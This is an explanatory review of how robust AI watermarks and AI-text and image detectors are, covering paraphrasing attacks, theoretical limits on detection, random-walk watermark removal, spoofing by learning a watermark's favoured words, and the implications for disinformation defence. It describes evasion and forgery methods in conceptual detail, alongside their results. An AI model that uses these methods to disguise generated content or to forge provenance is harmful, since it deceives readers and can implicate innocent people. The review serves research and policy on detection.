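# The fragility of watermarking and AI-generated content detection

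## Can AI-generated text still be recognised after it is paraphrased?

Programs that try to recognise AI-generated text mostly work in one of two ways. Some look for a watermark, a hidden signal that an AI system places in the text, pictures or sound it makes. Others, called post-hoc detectors, have no watermark to look for and judge a text by its statistical features alone.

Paraphrasing is the simplest way to evade both. A second language model rewords the first one's output, which weakens the statistical traces left by a watermark or by the first model's habitual style. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now obsolete, so their numbers are out of date, but the debate they started continues.

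### The 2023 experiments

In *Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan et al. (2023) gave a model from the open OPT family roughly the first 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of 1,000 news articles and had it write the next 300. The article's real continuation served as the human-written comparison. The model's output carried a green-list watermark, which biases each word choice towards a secretly chosen part of the vocabulary, the green list. The matching detector checks whether a text contains more of these green tokens than chance would produce.

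With its false positive rate, the share of human passages it wrongly flags, set at 1%, the detector caught 99.8% of the watermarked text from the 13-billion-parameter OPT model. After one round of paraphrasing, it caught 80.7% when a purpose-built paraphrasing model did the rewording and 54.6% when a small general chat model did. Detection fell below 50% after two rounds and below 20% after five. Paraphrasing reduced detection most for short texts, and at 50 or 100 tokens the detector then performed at about chance level.

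Results for detectors that don't use watermarks are more uneven and depend heavily on the setting. DetectGPT is a zero-shot detector, so it needs no training examples and relies on how probable the text is under a language model. A common measure of a detector's accuracy is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random AI-made text above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Paraphrasing GPT-2 news passages once lowered DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.965 to 0.598. OpenAI's large RoBERTa classifier, trained on GPT-2 output, still caught about 92% of the same paraphrased passages at a 1% false positive rate, and 80% when the attacker could try ten paraphrases against it. On text from the smaller OPT model, the classifier's detection rate fell from 95.6% to 47.9% after one paraphrase. On a collection of marketing and cybersecurity articles, it caught only 0.6% even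 before paraphrasing. A retrieval detector, which compares a text with a database of everything the model has generated, remained effective after one round of paraphrasing, but its detection rate fell below about 60% after five.

Paraphrasing is a useful attack only if the text keeps its meaning and remains well written. Crowd workers placed 70% of the purpose-built model's paraphrases in the top two of five grades for keeping the meaning, and 89% for grammar; the chat model scored 83% and 88%. These averages pool all five rounds of paraphrasing. By the fifth round, the purpose-built model's share for meaning had fallen to 61%, and raters judged that 17.5% of its outputs shared no more than a topic with the original. So with that model, detection rates were lowest when more than a third of the texts had lost or altered something significant. A spammer might accept this, but someone forging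 a news report would have to repair the text by hand or use a better paraphraser. Sadasivan et al. expected better paraphrasers, and these have since arrived.

### A ceiling on every detector

The experiments covered particular detectors. The same paper also contains a theorem about all of them. Write TV for the total variation distance between the distribution of AI text and that of human text, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. Then for any detector

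AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The formula holds because, at any threshold, a detector's true positive rate (the share of AI text it flags) can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. The best possible curve of true positive rate against false positive rate therefore starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and flattens out at 1. The area under this curve is the right-hand side of the formula. A TV of 0.5 allows an AUROC of up to 0.875, and a TV of 0.2 allows up to 0.68. Keeping false alarms low requires a higher TV. For example, catching 90% of AI text while flagging 1% of human text requires a TV of at least 0.89.

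This inequality holds for any two distributions, so applying it to language models requires the further premise that TV falls as models improve. Sadasivan et al. called this premise intuitive and hard to verify, and offered two small tests. In one, larger neural networks came closer to an artificial language of three-token sequences. In the other, larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to web text after the researchers collapsed the vocabulary into five classes. The second test is weak support because collapsing the vocabulary can only hide differences, so two distributions may converge over the five classes and stay far apart over the actual words.

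More recent data suggest the opposite, at least for text that nobody has tried to disguise. If a detector catches 99.9% of AI text at a 1% false positive rate, the same inequality implies that TV is at least 0.989 for that kind of text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite the same 4,000 scientific abstracts, and trained a separate detector for each version. At a 1% false positive rate, the median detector caught 99.9% of the AI text, and the one for Muse-Glimmer, a recent open-weight model from Meta (one whose parameters anyone can download), caught 97.4%. After three years of rapid progress, TV was still about 0.96 or higher on this admittedly narrow material.

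A likely reason is that developers do not train chat models to reproduce the full range of human writing. After learning from human text, a model goes through post-training, which makes it helpful but also gives it a recognisable style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared several detectors and found that the most accurate, the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, also responded most clearly to the difference between a raw model and its post-trained version. Evidently, a more capable model does not necessarily write more like a human. But the theorem also covers models tuned or prompted to mimic particular people, and the premise seems much more likely to hold for them.

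Sadasivan et al. noted that a watermark can keep TV high because it makes the model's output unlike anything a person would write by chance. The ceiling then stays close to 1 until an unmarked model rewords the text, after which the ceiling depends on the paraphraser's distribution. Descriptions of the theorem have changed accordingly. In 2023 other researchers discussed it under the heading "impossibility result", while the abstract of the 2025 journal version describes "a theoretical framework" that offers insight into the challenges of detection.

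### Evidence that adds up

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) made the first serious reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the bound but objected to applying it to one text at a time. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot has hundreds of posts to examine. For n independent samples, the relevant distance is the total variation (TV) between whole collections, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, provided there is any difference per post. The number of samples needed grows as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single post, so halving that distance quadruples the number of posts needed.

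Suppose a stylistic trait appears in 55% of AI posts and 45% of human ones. Using it to classify a single post gives an AUROC of 0.55, which is nearly useless. Counting the trait over 100 independent posts raises the AUROC to about 0.92, and over 400 posts to 0.998. The 0.92 figure slightly overstates how useful 100 posts would be. At a 1% false positive rate, they would identify only about a third of the bots, while 400 posts would identify about 95%.

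This result depends on the samples being independent. Posts from one account share an operator, a prompt and usually a subject, so a trait that appears in one post is more likely to appear in the next. If any two posts from an account have a correlation of just 0.1 in this trait, the account never provides more evidence than ten independent posts would, and the AUROC levels off near 0.67 however many posts are collected. Chakraborty and colleagues address dependence in a second theorem, in which the required number of samples rises with the strength of the correlation and the size of each correlated group. They still conclude that detection is possible, but the extra samples need to contain new material.

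The experiments support the direction of the claim better than its size. Paraphrasing lowered detection by about 15%, and longer texts were still easier to detect than short ones. In another test, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal width, two independent texts should raise it only to about 0.81, so something besides the extra evidence probably helped, perhaps how the pairs were assembled.

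The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) pointed out that an investigator can collect more samples at will from a chatbot or a suspected bot account, whereas a teacher with one essay has only that sample.

Longer text helps watermark detection in the same way that extra samples do. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) argued in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that a paraphrase nearly always keeps some of the original words and phrases, and therefore some of the watermark signal. Their detector counts green tokens and expresses the surplus as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the count expected in unmarked text. If a watermark makes half the vocabulary green at each step and a paraphrase leaves 56% of the tokens green, a 200-token text has a z-score of 1.7, which about one in 22 human texts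 would reach by chance. At 2,000 tokens the z-score rises to 5.4, which fewer than one in ten million human texts would reach by chance.

"On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models" tested a watermark that makes a model favour a "green" quarter of the vocabulary at each step. After machine paraphrasing, detection AUROC stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. The researchers also paid 14 graduate students to remove the watermark by hand, with gift certificates for the most successful. The students weakened it more than the machine paraphrasers did, but 800 tokens of their text were still enough, on average, to detect it at a false positive rate of one in 100,000.

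Longer text makes a watermark easier to detect after paraphrasing, but only within limits. Paraphrasers tend to shorten the text as well as weaken the watermark, and the chat model in these tests sometimes cut the length by more than half. The length needed for detection also rises with the inverse square of the surplus of green tokens over the share expected by chance. If a paraphrase leaves 53% of tokens green instead of 56%, the same confidence takes 8,000 tokens. If no surplus is left, more text doesn't help.

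### Watermark tests since 2025

Newer results are mixed. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applied a watermark to models that do not write strictly from left to right. Paraphrasing and translation into Chinese and back both weakened it, but detection recovered with longer texts. In *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026), three kinds of watermark kept AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.87 after three rounds of paraphrasing. In *VOW* (2026), no scheme in the comparison stayed reliably detectable after a recent OpenAI model reworded the text. For one scheme, the true positive rate fell towards zero as tokens were added, whereas the length argument predicts that detection improves with longer texts.

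The two camps disagree less than their wording suggests. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87 corresponds to catching roughly 12 to 24% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, which is about the result Sadasivan et al. got. A signal can therefore remain after paraphrasing, as one side reports, and still be too weak to act on for a single text, as the other reports.

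SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for its Gemini models, matters more because it is in use. Outsiders mostly test the open-source version, since the deployed one returns a verdict without a score. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) tested SynthID-Text on five prompts and found that paraphrasing weakened detection. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing erased the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. But those 59 were only 20% of the watermarked texts, so the mark was already faint before paraphrasing, and its loss is little evidence of how a stronger one would fare. The same paper cites a 2025 test with milder losses, where the true positive rate fell to 50% after paraphrasing and 23% after translation.

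### Detectors without a watermark

Post-hoc detectors have improved a great deal since 2023, and the best are now commercial. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open-source RoBERTa model on 1,992 human passages, from restaurant reviews to novels, and on matching texts by four leading models of the time. At a mid-range threshold, Pangram flagged no human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of human passages. The RoBERTa model, a relative of the classifier that had resisted paraphrasing best in 2023, labelled over 90% of human passages as AI.

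The audit then tested the detectors on the AI texts after "humanizer" software had rewritten them to avoid detection. Pangram detected them almost as well as before. GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. The third product, Originality.ai, missed up to 21% of shorter texts.

Smaller tests gave similar results for undisguised text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero classified 200 human and 200 AI texts without error. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions available in June 2026. Neither product flagged any of 495 human passages as AI, and they missed almost none of the AI text written from a plain prompt. When the models had five samples of an author's work to imitate, the three commercial detectors missed 10 to 18% of the AI text overall, and about a quarter or more of the scientific passages. The theorem's premise applies here because a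 model imitating one person's style produces text closer to human writing than a model given no style to imitate.

Ordinary paraphrasing has become somewhat less effective at disguising AI-generated text, since the paraphrase is itself AI-generated. Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, found that it even raised detection by two newer detectors. However, paraphrasing optimised against a detector cut detection by an average of 88% across eight detectors.

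The biggest failures of 2026 have a more mundane cause, which is that the detectors had not been trained on the model that rewrote the text. Both the 2023 theorem and the reply to it concern an ideal detector with exact information about how the AI writes, but real detectors have only their training data. When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on Meta's earlier models only, it caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer as well caught 97.4%, so the rewrites still contained the information needed to detect them. Pangram showed the same weakness in their tests, missing 6.5% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, with no clear trend by model release date. The vendor retired that version of Pangram weeks later, so the 79.8% may already be out of date, but the next unfamiliar model can cause the same problem.

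Outside the laboratory, there are no confirmed labels to check a detector against. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI and half human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and Pangram had labelled 108 of those as AI. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that these frequent users are also accurate and robust judges, although no platform could have them check every post.

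### Spoofing and false accusations

Detectors can also be spoofed, meaning that someone deliberately makes human-written text test as AI-generated, for instance to embarrass the developer of the supposed source. Sadasivan et al. queried a watermarked OPT model a million times to estimate which words the watermark favoured after each of 181 common words. People could then write sentences using the favoured words. The detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.013, far worse than guessing, because it nearly always rated the human-written forgeries as more watermarked than the model's own text. Where the scheme must stay secret, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend making the green list of favoured tokens depend on several preceding tokens, which makes it harder to learn. Retrieval detectors are easier to fool. Asking a model to reword a person's essay worked every time, because the database stores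 the reworded version as the model's output and the original essay then matches it.

Most false accusations do not involve forgery. Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned in 2023 that post-hoc detectors could not keep false positives low across all kinds of writing, citing a finding by Liang and colleagues that GPT detectors were biased against non-native writers of English. Detectors of that period relied on predictability, and a writer who uses a smaller range of words and set phrases produces more predictable text, which by that measure resembles a language model's. The low error rates of 2025 and 2026 do not show that the bias has gone. Epoch AI took its human passages from well-known authors, Nakajima and Mizuno took theirs from a leading scientific journal, and neither test reported results for non-native writers as a group.

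Many of these writers now use AI to polish their English, which can also get their work flagged. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, found that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a language model reworked the prose of those abstracts and a more recent set, Pangram flagged 64 to 80% and GPTZero 38 to 49%. The instructions asked for better and more human-sounding prose, which goes beyond correcting grammar, so a journal that bans AI rewriting might consider these flags correct, but a student whose university permits it would not. When humanizer software altered the AI rewrites, the detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them, so in this test people who used AI openly were more likely to be flagged than people who disguised its use.

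Nakajima and Mizuno describe how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its position paper track with Pangram in 2026 and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review. In their own test, Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts. If its error rate is the same for position papers, a track of about 970 papers would probably contain no wrongly flagged human text, and the disputes would be about how much help from a model an author may accept. An institution that runs many detectors together to catch the text a single detector misses will also flag more human writing. When Nakajima and Mizuno combined 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1%, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged one human abstract in eight.

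## Can any watermark survive an attacker who only has to keep the quality?

A paraphrase has to keep a text's meaning, but *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who only has to keep its quality. For someone who wants an essay on a given topic, any essay that would get the same grade will do. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, no watermark in text or images can resist removal by such an attacker.

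The theorem concerns strong watermarks. A watermark is strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without clearly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark resists only a stated set of changes, such as cropping an image or replacing a limited number of words. Zhang and colleagues don't expect weak watermarks to stop a determined attacker, but they think these watermarks are still useful for tracing exact copies, keeping AI text out of training data and making cheating or misinformation harder.

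### The theorem and its proof

The theorem's assumptions favor the defender. The detector uses a secret key and may see the prompt, and the watermark's designer may change the model's internals. The attacker can only send prompts to the model, has less computing power than the model's owner, and need not know which watermark the model uses. An attacker with an equally good unmarked model would not need to remove the watermark, since that model could write a fresh answer.

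The first assumption is that the attacker can judge quality. Formally, a function Q(x, y) grades response y to prompt x from 0 to 1, and the attacker can look up the grade of any response. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes, for instance by having a weak open model refill a few blanked-out words. At least a fixed share of these changes must not lower the quality. The changes must also be able to turn any good response into any other in a manageable number of steps, with every response along the way also good.

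The attack is then a random walk. The attacker repeatedly makes a random change and keeps it only if the result is at least as good as the original response.

The proof that this works begins with the false positive rate. If a piece of writing, such as a student's essay, is fixed before the secret key is drawn at random, a usable detector must have only a small probability p of flagging it, or it would accuse innocent people. The same limit applies to every other fixed text, including each response the model might have written.

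The next step is a standard fact about random walks. If a walk can reach every good response and doesn't return to the same places at regular intervals, the probability of finding it at any particular response settles towards a long-run value, wherever it began. These long-run values depend on the prompt, the quality bar and the kind of changes, but not on the key. Once the walk has come within a total variation distance d of them, its end point is almost as good as a response picked by someone who has never seen the watermark, so

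Pr[end point flagged] ≤ p + d.

With p and d both at 1%, the detector flags at most 2% of end points, hardly more than it flags of human work.

How long the walk must be is a harder matter. The number of accepted steps is at most proportional to

1/(1 − g) · log(1/(m·d)),

where m is the long-run probability of the least likely response, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the longer the walk remembers its start. The logarithm takes care of the vast number of possible texts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰⁰ texts of 200 tokens, but if all were equally likely, the natural logarithm of 1/m would still be only about 2,200. The trouble is the other factor. If good responses form clusters with few paths between them, g is extremely close to 1 and the walk may outlast any attacker's patience. Nobody can calculate g for a real language model.

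In their informal theorem, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state that the attack succeeds with a probability close to 1, but in the simplified formal version in the conference paper, they guarantee only about one half. They state the formal version's conditions in terms of the median quality of the model's responses, which does not depend on the key.

### Why stronger models might favour the attacker

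Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The watermarked model can itself judge quality, on the principle that checking work is easier than producing it, and models that handle images and sound can judge those too.

They also offer a thought experiment in which a prompt has N good responses. The attacker asks for a response that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition that a random response meets with probability 1/N. On average only one good response qualifies, so a model that meets the condition has no choices left in which to hide a watermark. Models in 2023 could not follow such an instruction, and for an essay N is so large that finding the one qualifying response might be beyond any model. Even so, each added condition that a model can satisfy removes some of the choices that a watermark needs.

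The attacker also needs a prompt that allows many good answers. A mathematical problem with one correct answer in a fixed format leaves no room for a watermark or a random walk. For other prompts, how much the attacker gains from ignoring the meaning depends on how specific the prompt is. A student with a broad essay question can accept almost any competent essay. A propagandist who wants a particular false claim about a particular person has to put the claim in the prompt, and the walk can then change only the text around it.

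### The attack in practice

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on 200-token news passages generated by Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, with three published watermarks. The average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list watermark of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a related scheme called Unigram, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a third called EXP. About 5% of unmarked texts score above 1.645 by chance. The researchers ran the attack long enough to bring the average below that score, though individual texts could still score above it.

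GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, compared the attacked texts with the originals. A strong preference for the attacked text counted as 1, a strong preference for the original as −1 and anything else as 0. The averages lay between −0.07 and −0.09, so strong preferences for the original outnumbered those for the attacked text by seven to nine per hundred comparisons. This loss is small, but the measure is lenient because it ignores slight preferences and leaves out the texts on which the attack failed.

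The 2024 version adds a test on images, in which the attacker repaints small random patches. The average p-value (the probability that an unmarked image would look at least as marked) rose from about 0.000006 to 0.06 for the Stable Signature watermark and from about 0.00002 to 0.21 for Invisible Watermark. The images matched their prompts almost as well as before, and GPT-4's average scores were −0.09 and −0.14. Zhang and colleagues call these results preliminary because the repainting model was not much weaker than the models that made the images. An attacker with such a model might do nearly as well by generating a new, unmarked picture.

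### Testing the assumptions

In the main reply, *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on text by the larger Llama 3.1 70B. They used three watermarks and seven kinds of change, ranging in scale from single words to whole documents.

To test whether a long enough walk removes all trace of the response it starts from, they took two responses to the same prompt, ran the walk from one of them for between 100 and 1,000 steps, and had a language model pick which of the two the result came from. Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the rest. If the walk had removed every trace, the model would have been right only about half the time.

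This is strong evidence that the walk had not come close to its long-run distribution, and the proof guarantees nothing unless it does. It is much weaker evidence that the watermark survives, because the attacker only has to remove the watermark, not every trace of the starting text. An essay can keep its subject and line of argument, and so remain easy to trace, after the word choices that carried the watermark are gone.

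Judging quality also proved harder than the theorem assumes. The researchers collected 795 human verdicts on whether a series of changes had made a text worse, and compared automatic judges with them. The best judge was a version of GPT-4o trained for the task, with an F1 score of 77.4%. F1 accounts for both wrong approvals and wrong rejections, though the paper's abstract calls the figure accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B, judging changes to its own watermarked output, scored 67 to 71% without extra training. Over hundreds of steps these mistakes accumulate, and the text either deteriorates or stops changing.

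With a cheaper judge about as good as Llama, the attack lowered the detection score to the range of unmarked text in 26.1% of cases. Human reviewers compared a sample of these successes with the originals and found that most were worse, which reduced the estimated success rate to 10.5%.

Those averages cover all 21 combinations of watermark and type of change, including several that almost never worked. A sensible attacker would choose the type of change that works best against the given watermark. When only texts that kept their quality are counted, the best type succeeded in 18% of cases against the Adaptive watermark, 23% against the green list and 49% against SIR. These figures are rough, because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts per combination, but they suggest that the choice of watermark matters a good deal and that the averages understate the threat.

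Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small edits can always lead from one good response to another without losing quality along the way. Suppose a prompt asks for a story, and *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* are both excellent answers. A chain of small edits from one to the other would have to pass through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject. Good responses may therefore form separate clusters, although the researchers acknowledge that larger edits or a tolerance for brief dips in quality might connect them. The separation may not matter much to the attacker, provided the cluster that contains the original also contains plenty of unmarked texts.

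The theorem still stands, since it covers only what follows if the assumptions hold. But the reply undermines the claim that these assumptions "typically hold in practice", at least for long texts and the models of early 2025. The reply accepts that better judges could make the attack viable, and models have improved a lot since. Zhang and colleagues never presented the random walk as the most efficient way to remove a watermark, and the practical case against text watermarks rests more on the paraphrasing results than on this theorem.

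### A limit that needs no judge

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *Watermarks in the Sand*, proves a narrower result without either of the earlier paper's assumptions. It treats a watermark as a secret string of bits hidden in the content. If an attacker replaces every bit with a coin toss, about half of them change and the new string has no connection with the key. A detector that still flagged it would also have to flag other random strings, and therefore unmarked content. No such watermark can survive an attacker who can change more than half of its bits. Suitable codes do survive below one half, so the limit is exact. For an alphabet of q symbols, the limit is a share of 1 − 1/q.

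As in the earlier proof, the attacker wins by reaching something independent of the key, but this theorem also puts the number of changed bits at half. It doesn't establish how much an attacker must damage the image or text to change that many. For one recent image watermark, by Gunn, Zhao and Song, ordinary cropping and resizing changed about half of the hidden bits and left the picture looking the same.

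Francati and colleagues conclude that image watermarks are particularly fragile, because removing a text watermark usually takes extensive edits. That seems too general, since Google's watermark withstands cropping very well.

### Image watermarks under everyday edits and under attack

In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Google's image watermark on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as rotation, compression and colour filters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector found the watermark in 99.98% of the edited images, and in 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The seven other watermarks tested had average detection rates between 66% and 91% over the same edits at ordinary strengths.

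Unlike these edits, the attack in *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is meant to remove watermarks. It removed SynthID from all 20 images tested, according to the check built into Google's Gemini. Its combined score for image quality was 3.87, against 4.07 for the only attack in the comparison that failed. A result of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 86%, which would still be enough for most attackers.

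The two results do not conflict. The review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that surviving compression, deliberate editing and regeneration by another model are different properties, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the others. SynthID appears to be an excellent weak watermark. Gowal and colleagues do not claim more. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

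### Traces left by removal

An attacker who removes a watermark usually wants the image to pass as an ordinary one. Goonatilake and Ateniese (2026), in *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers have overlooked this. They count an attack as successful only if the watermark is gone, the image still looks like the original, and nothing in it reveals that someone ran a removal program. Ateniese also co-wrote *Watermarks in the Sand*, and the random walk is one of the six attacks in the 2026 study.

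For each of six attacks, the researchers trained an image classifier to tell attacked images from clean ones. At a 1% false positive rate, these classifiers detected between 99.1% and almost 100% of the attacked images. A single classifier trained on all six attacks detected 97.6%. The classifiers detected attacked images whether or not the attack had removed the watermark. One attack removed it from only 2 of 186 images, and its classifier still detected 99.8% of its output.

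The researchers then put 150 watermarked images through each of five attacks and applied all three tests to the 750 results. Only one image passed all three. It was also the only one to escape the classifier, so the outcome depended almost entirely on the traces. That image came from the random walk, which removed the watermark from all 150 of its images but kept only 64 close enough to the original. Zhang and colleagues' attacker has to match only the quality, so it would not need to stay that close. The watermark in these tests was also fairly easy to remove, because it was of a kind that cropping and resizing can erase.

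Trying to hide the traces did not help much. When the researchers steered the random walk towards images that looked untouched, 26 of 30 results lost the watermark, but the classifier detected all 26. It missed the other four, which still had the watermark. In another experiment, an attack aimed at one classifier fooled it on nearly every image, but a newly trained classifier separated the same images from clean ones perfectly.

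For the attack that the researchers checked in most detail, converting every image to the same uncompressed format left the results unchanged, so the classifiers were not just detecting file formats. It is harder to rule out that they were detecting general signs of AI processing. They flagged 0.4 to 4% of innocent images that had been lightly processed, but this processing was milder than a full attack, so a real photograph heavily retouched with an AI tool might still be flagged. *RemTraceNet* (2026), which also trains detectors for particular removal methods, has the same gap, since its experiments do not cover all kinds of harmless editing. Goonatilake and Ateniese therefore advise treating a positive result as a reason to look closer, not as proof of wrongdoing.

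Each classifier was trained on thousands of examples from the attack it was meant to detect, and the study does not show that it would detect a new one. Compression also weakens the traces that attacks leave. For one attack, resaving the images as JPEGs, which happens routinely when people share pictures, lowered detection to 70% at a 1% false positive rate and to 41% at 0.1%.

*Vanishing Watermarks* (2026) reports no obvious, consistent traces in images after watermark removal, while Cao and colleagues explored a detector for the output of their own attack and found it promising. These findings conflict only weakly, because a network trained to recognise cleaned images can pick up patterns that are not obvious. *Vanishing Watermarks* mentions such a network only as a possible defence.

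However, removing a watermark need not leave traces. Goonatilake and Ateniese prove this for an idealised case in which an image divides into content that must stay and fine detail that may vary. Suppose a program could replace the detail with a fresh sample of the detail normally found in clean images with the same content, without changing the picture too much. Its output would follow exactly the same distribution as clean images, so no test could distinguish the two better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power and the secret key. Nobody knows how to build such a program for real images. It would have to be a very good model of what ordinary pictures look like, which developers of image generators are also trying to build.

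## What does this mean for defences against disinformation and misuse?

The usefulness of a removable watermark depends on who is using the AI system. Many people who spread AI-made content don't try to hide its origin. Someone might share a striking picture without asking where it came from, or a student might paste in an essay straight from a chatbot. A watermark can catch these people, most reliably with images, and a platform that reads it automatically can label far more posts than human checkers could review. It also catches people who want to hide the origin but make little effort to do so, since cropping or compressing a picture hardly affects a mark like Google's.

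A state propaganda office or a professional fraud ring has the resources to attack a watermark and to check the result against a public detector before posting. It may not need to, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off its watermarking and produce content that has no mark to remove. This takes some technical knowledge but no skill at attacking watermarks.

The official case for marking AI-generated content is that most people who misuse it won't take care to remove the mark. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content* (2025), which Australia and Canada led, cites research that found watermarks reliable against "less sophisticated adversaries" and useful for reducing harm at scale. The institutes also accept that attackers can defeat even the strongest watermarks, and that no single technique gives reliable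 protection.

The case against relying on marks is that people who get used to labels on AI images may start to trust images without them, which will include fakes made by the most determined liars. The size of this effect is uncertain, and the institutes list the influence of labelling on public trust as an open question. The risk is a good reason not to present unlabelled content as verified, though it does little to justify leaving all AI content unmarked.

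### What a detector's result is worth

Suppose that half of 1,000 images are AI-made, and a detector finds marks in 300 of those 500 and in none of the real ones. Of the 700 images with no detected mark, 200 are AI-made, so a clean result lowers the probability that an image is AI-made from 50% to 29%. That is some evidence that the image is real, but far from proof. The calculation assumes ordinary images. If somebody had a motive to fake a particular picture and could remove or avoid the mark, an investigator would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

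Finding a watermark is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead. Sadasivan et al. showed that people can forge a text watermark, and forgery is also a concern for images. For example, an army's supporters could take a genuine photograph of soldiers shooting at a crowd, add an AI company's watermark to a copy, circulate it and invite journalists to test it. The detector would correctly report a watermark, and many people could conclude that the shooting never happened. The photographer's best reply would be to produce the original file, but by then the doubt may have spread. The institutes name spoofed provenance as a threat and ask whether labelling systems could help someone discredit real content.

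The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what liars gain by dismissing true evidence as fake. The gain grows as the public learns how good fakes have become, and a liar doesn't need a forged watermark to benefit. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, found that false claims of misinformation helped politicians keep support after written reports of a scandal but did little against video. Their experiments predate today's video generators, so video may no longer be as hard to dismiss. Watermarks don't help much in rebutting these claims, because a liar can always say that the forger removed the mark.

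When AI content is rare, false accusations can also make up a large share of a detector's flags. If 1% of a million posts are AI-made, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 9,000 of the 10,000 AI posts and 9,900 of the 990,000 human ones, so 52% of its flags are wrong. If 10% of the posts were AI-made, the same detector would flag 90,000 AI posts and 9,000 human ones, and only 9% of its flags would be wrong.

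Watermark detectors have an advantage over other detectors because their designers can often set the false positive rate much lower. Given about a million human posts and 10,000 AI posts, a watermark detector that wrongly flagged one human post in 100,000 and caught only half of the AI posts would flag 5,000 posts correctly and about ten wrongly. That would make it much better for automatic labelling, although it would miss the other 5,000 AI posts.

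### Harms that remain with perfect detection

Some AI-generated content causes harm even when it is labelled as fake, as when a sexual deepfake humiliates the person it depicts. The institutes therefore treat child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images separately from deception, and focus on stopping models from producing them and people from spreading them. A watermark doesn't undo the harm, though it might help an investigator identify the service that produced an image.

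Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, found that a warning raised the share of viewers who recognised a deepfake from 10.7% to 21.6%. The warning said only that at least one of five videos was fake, and a viewer who picked one at random would have been right 20% of the time. So a general warning doesn't teach people to spot fakes. A label on the fake itself, which a watermark makes possible, might work much better if viewers notice and believe it.

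The hard part of a disinformation campaign may be reaching people rather than making the content. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, argued that AI gives propagandists more volume and better translations but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion and sees only the campaigns it catches. Still, a pro-Russian operation that OpenAI described in August 2026 fits his argument, since it depended more on looking credible than on clever fakes.

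The operation promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts that claimed to be based in Israel. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, notes that the operation used no dramatic deepfakes or large numbers of bots. The operators filled the institute's pages with enough material to make it look legitimate and used social media to draw people there. They also put real researchers' names on work that wasn't theirs, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*.

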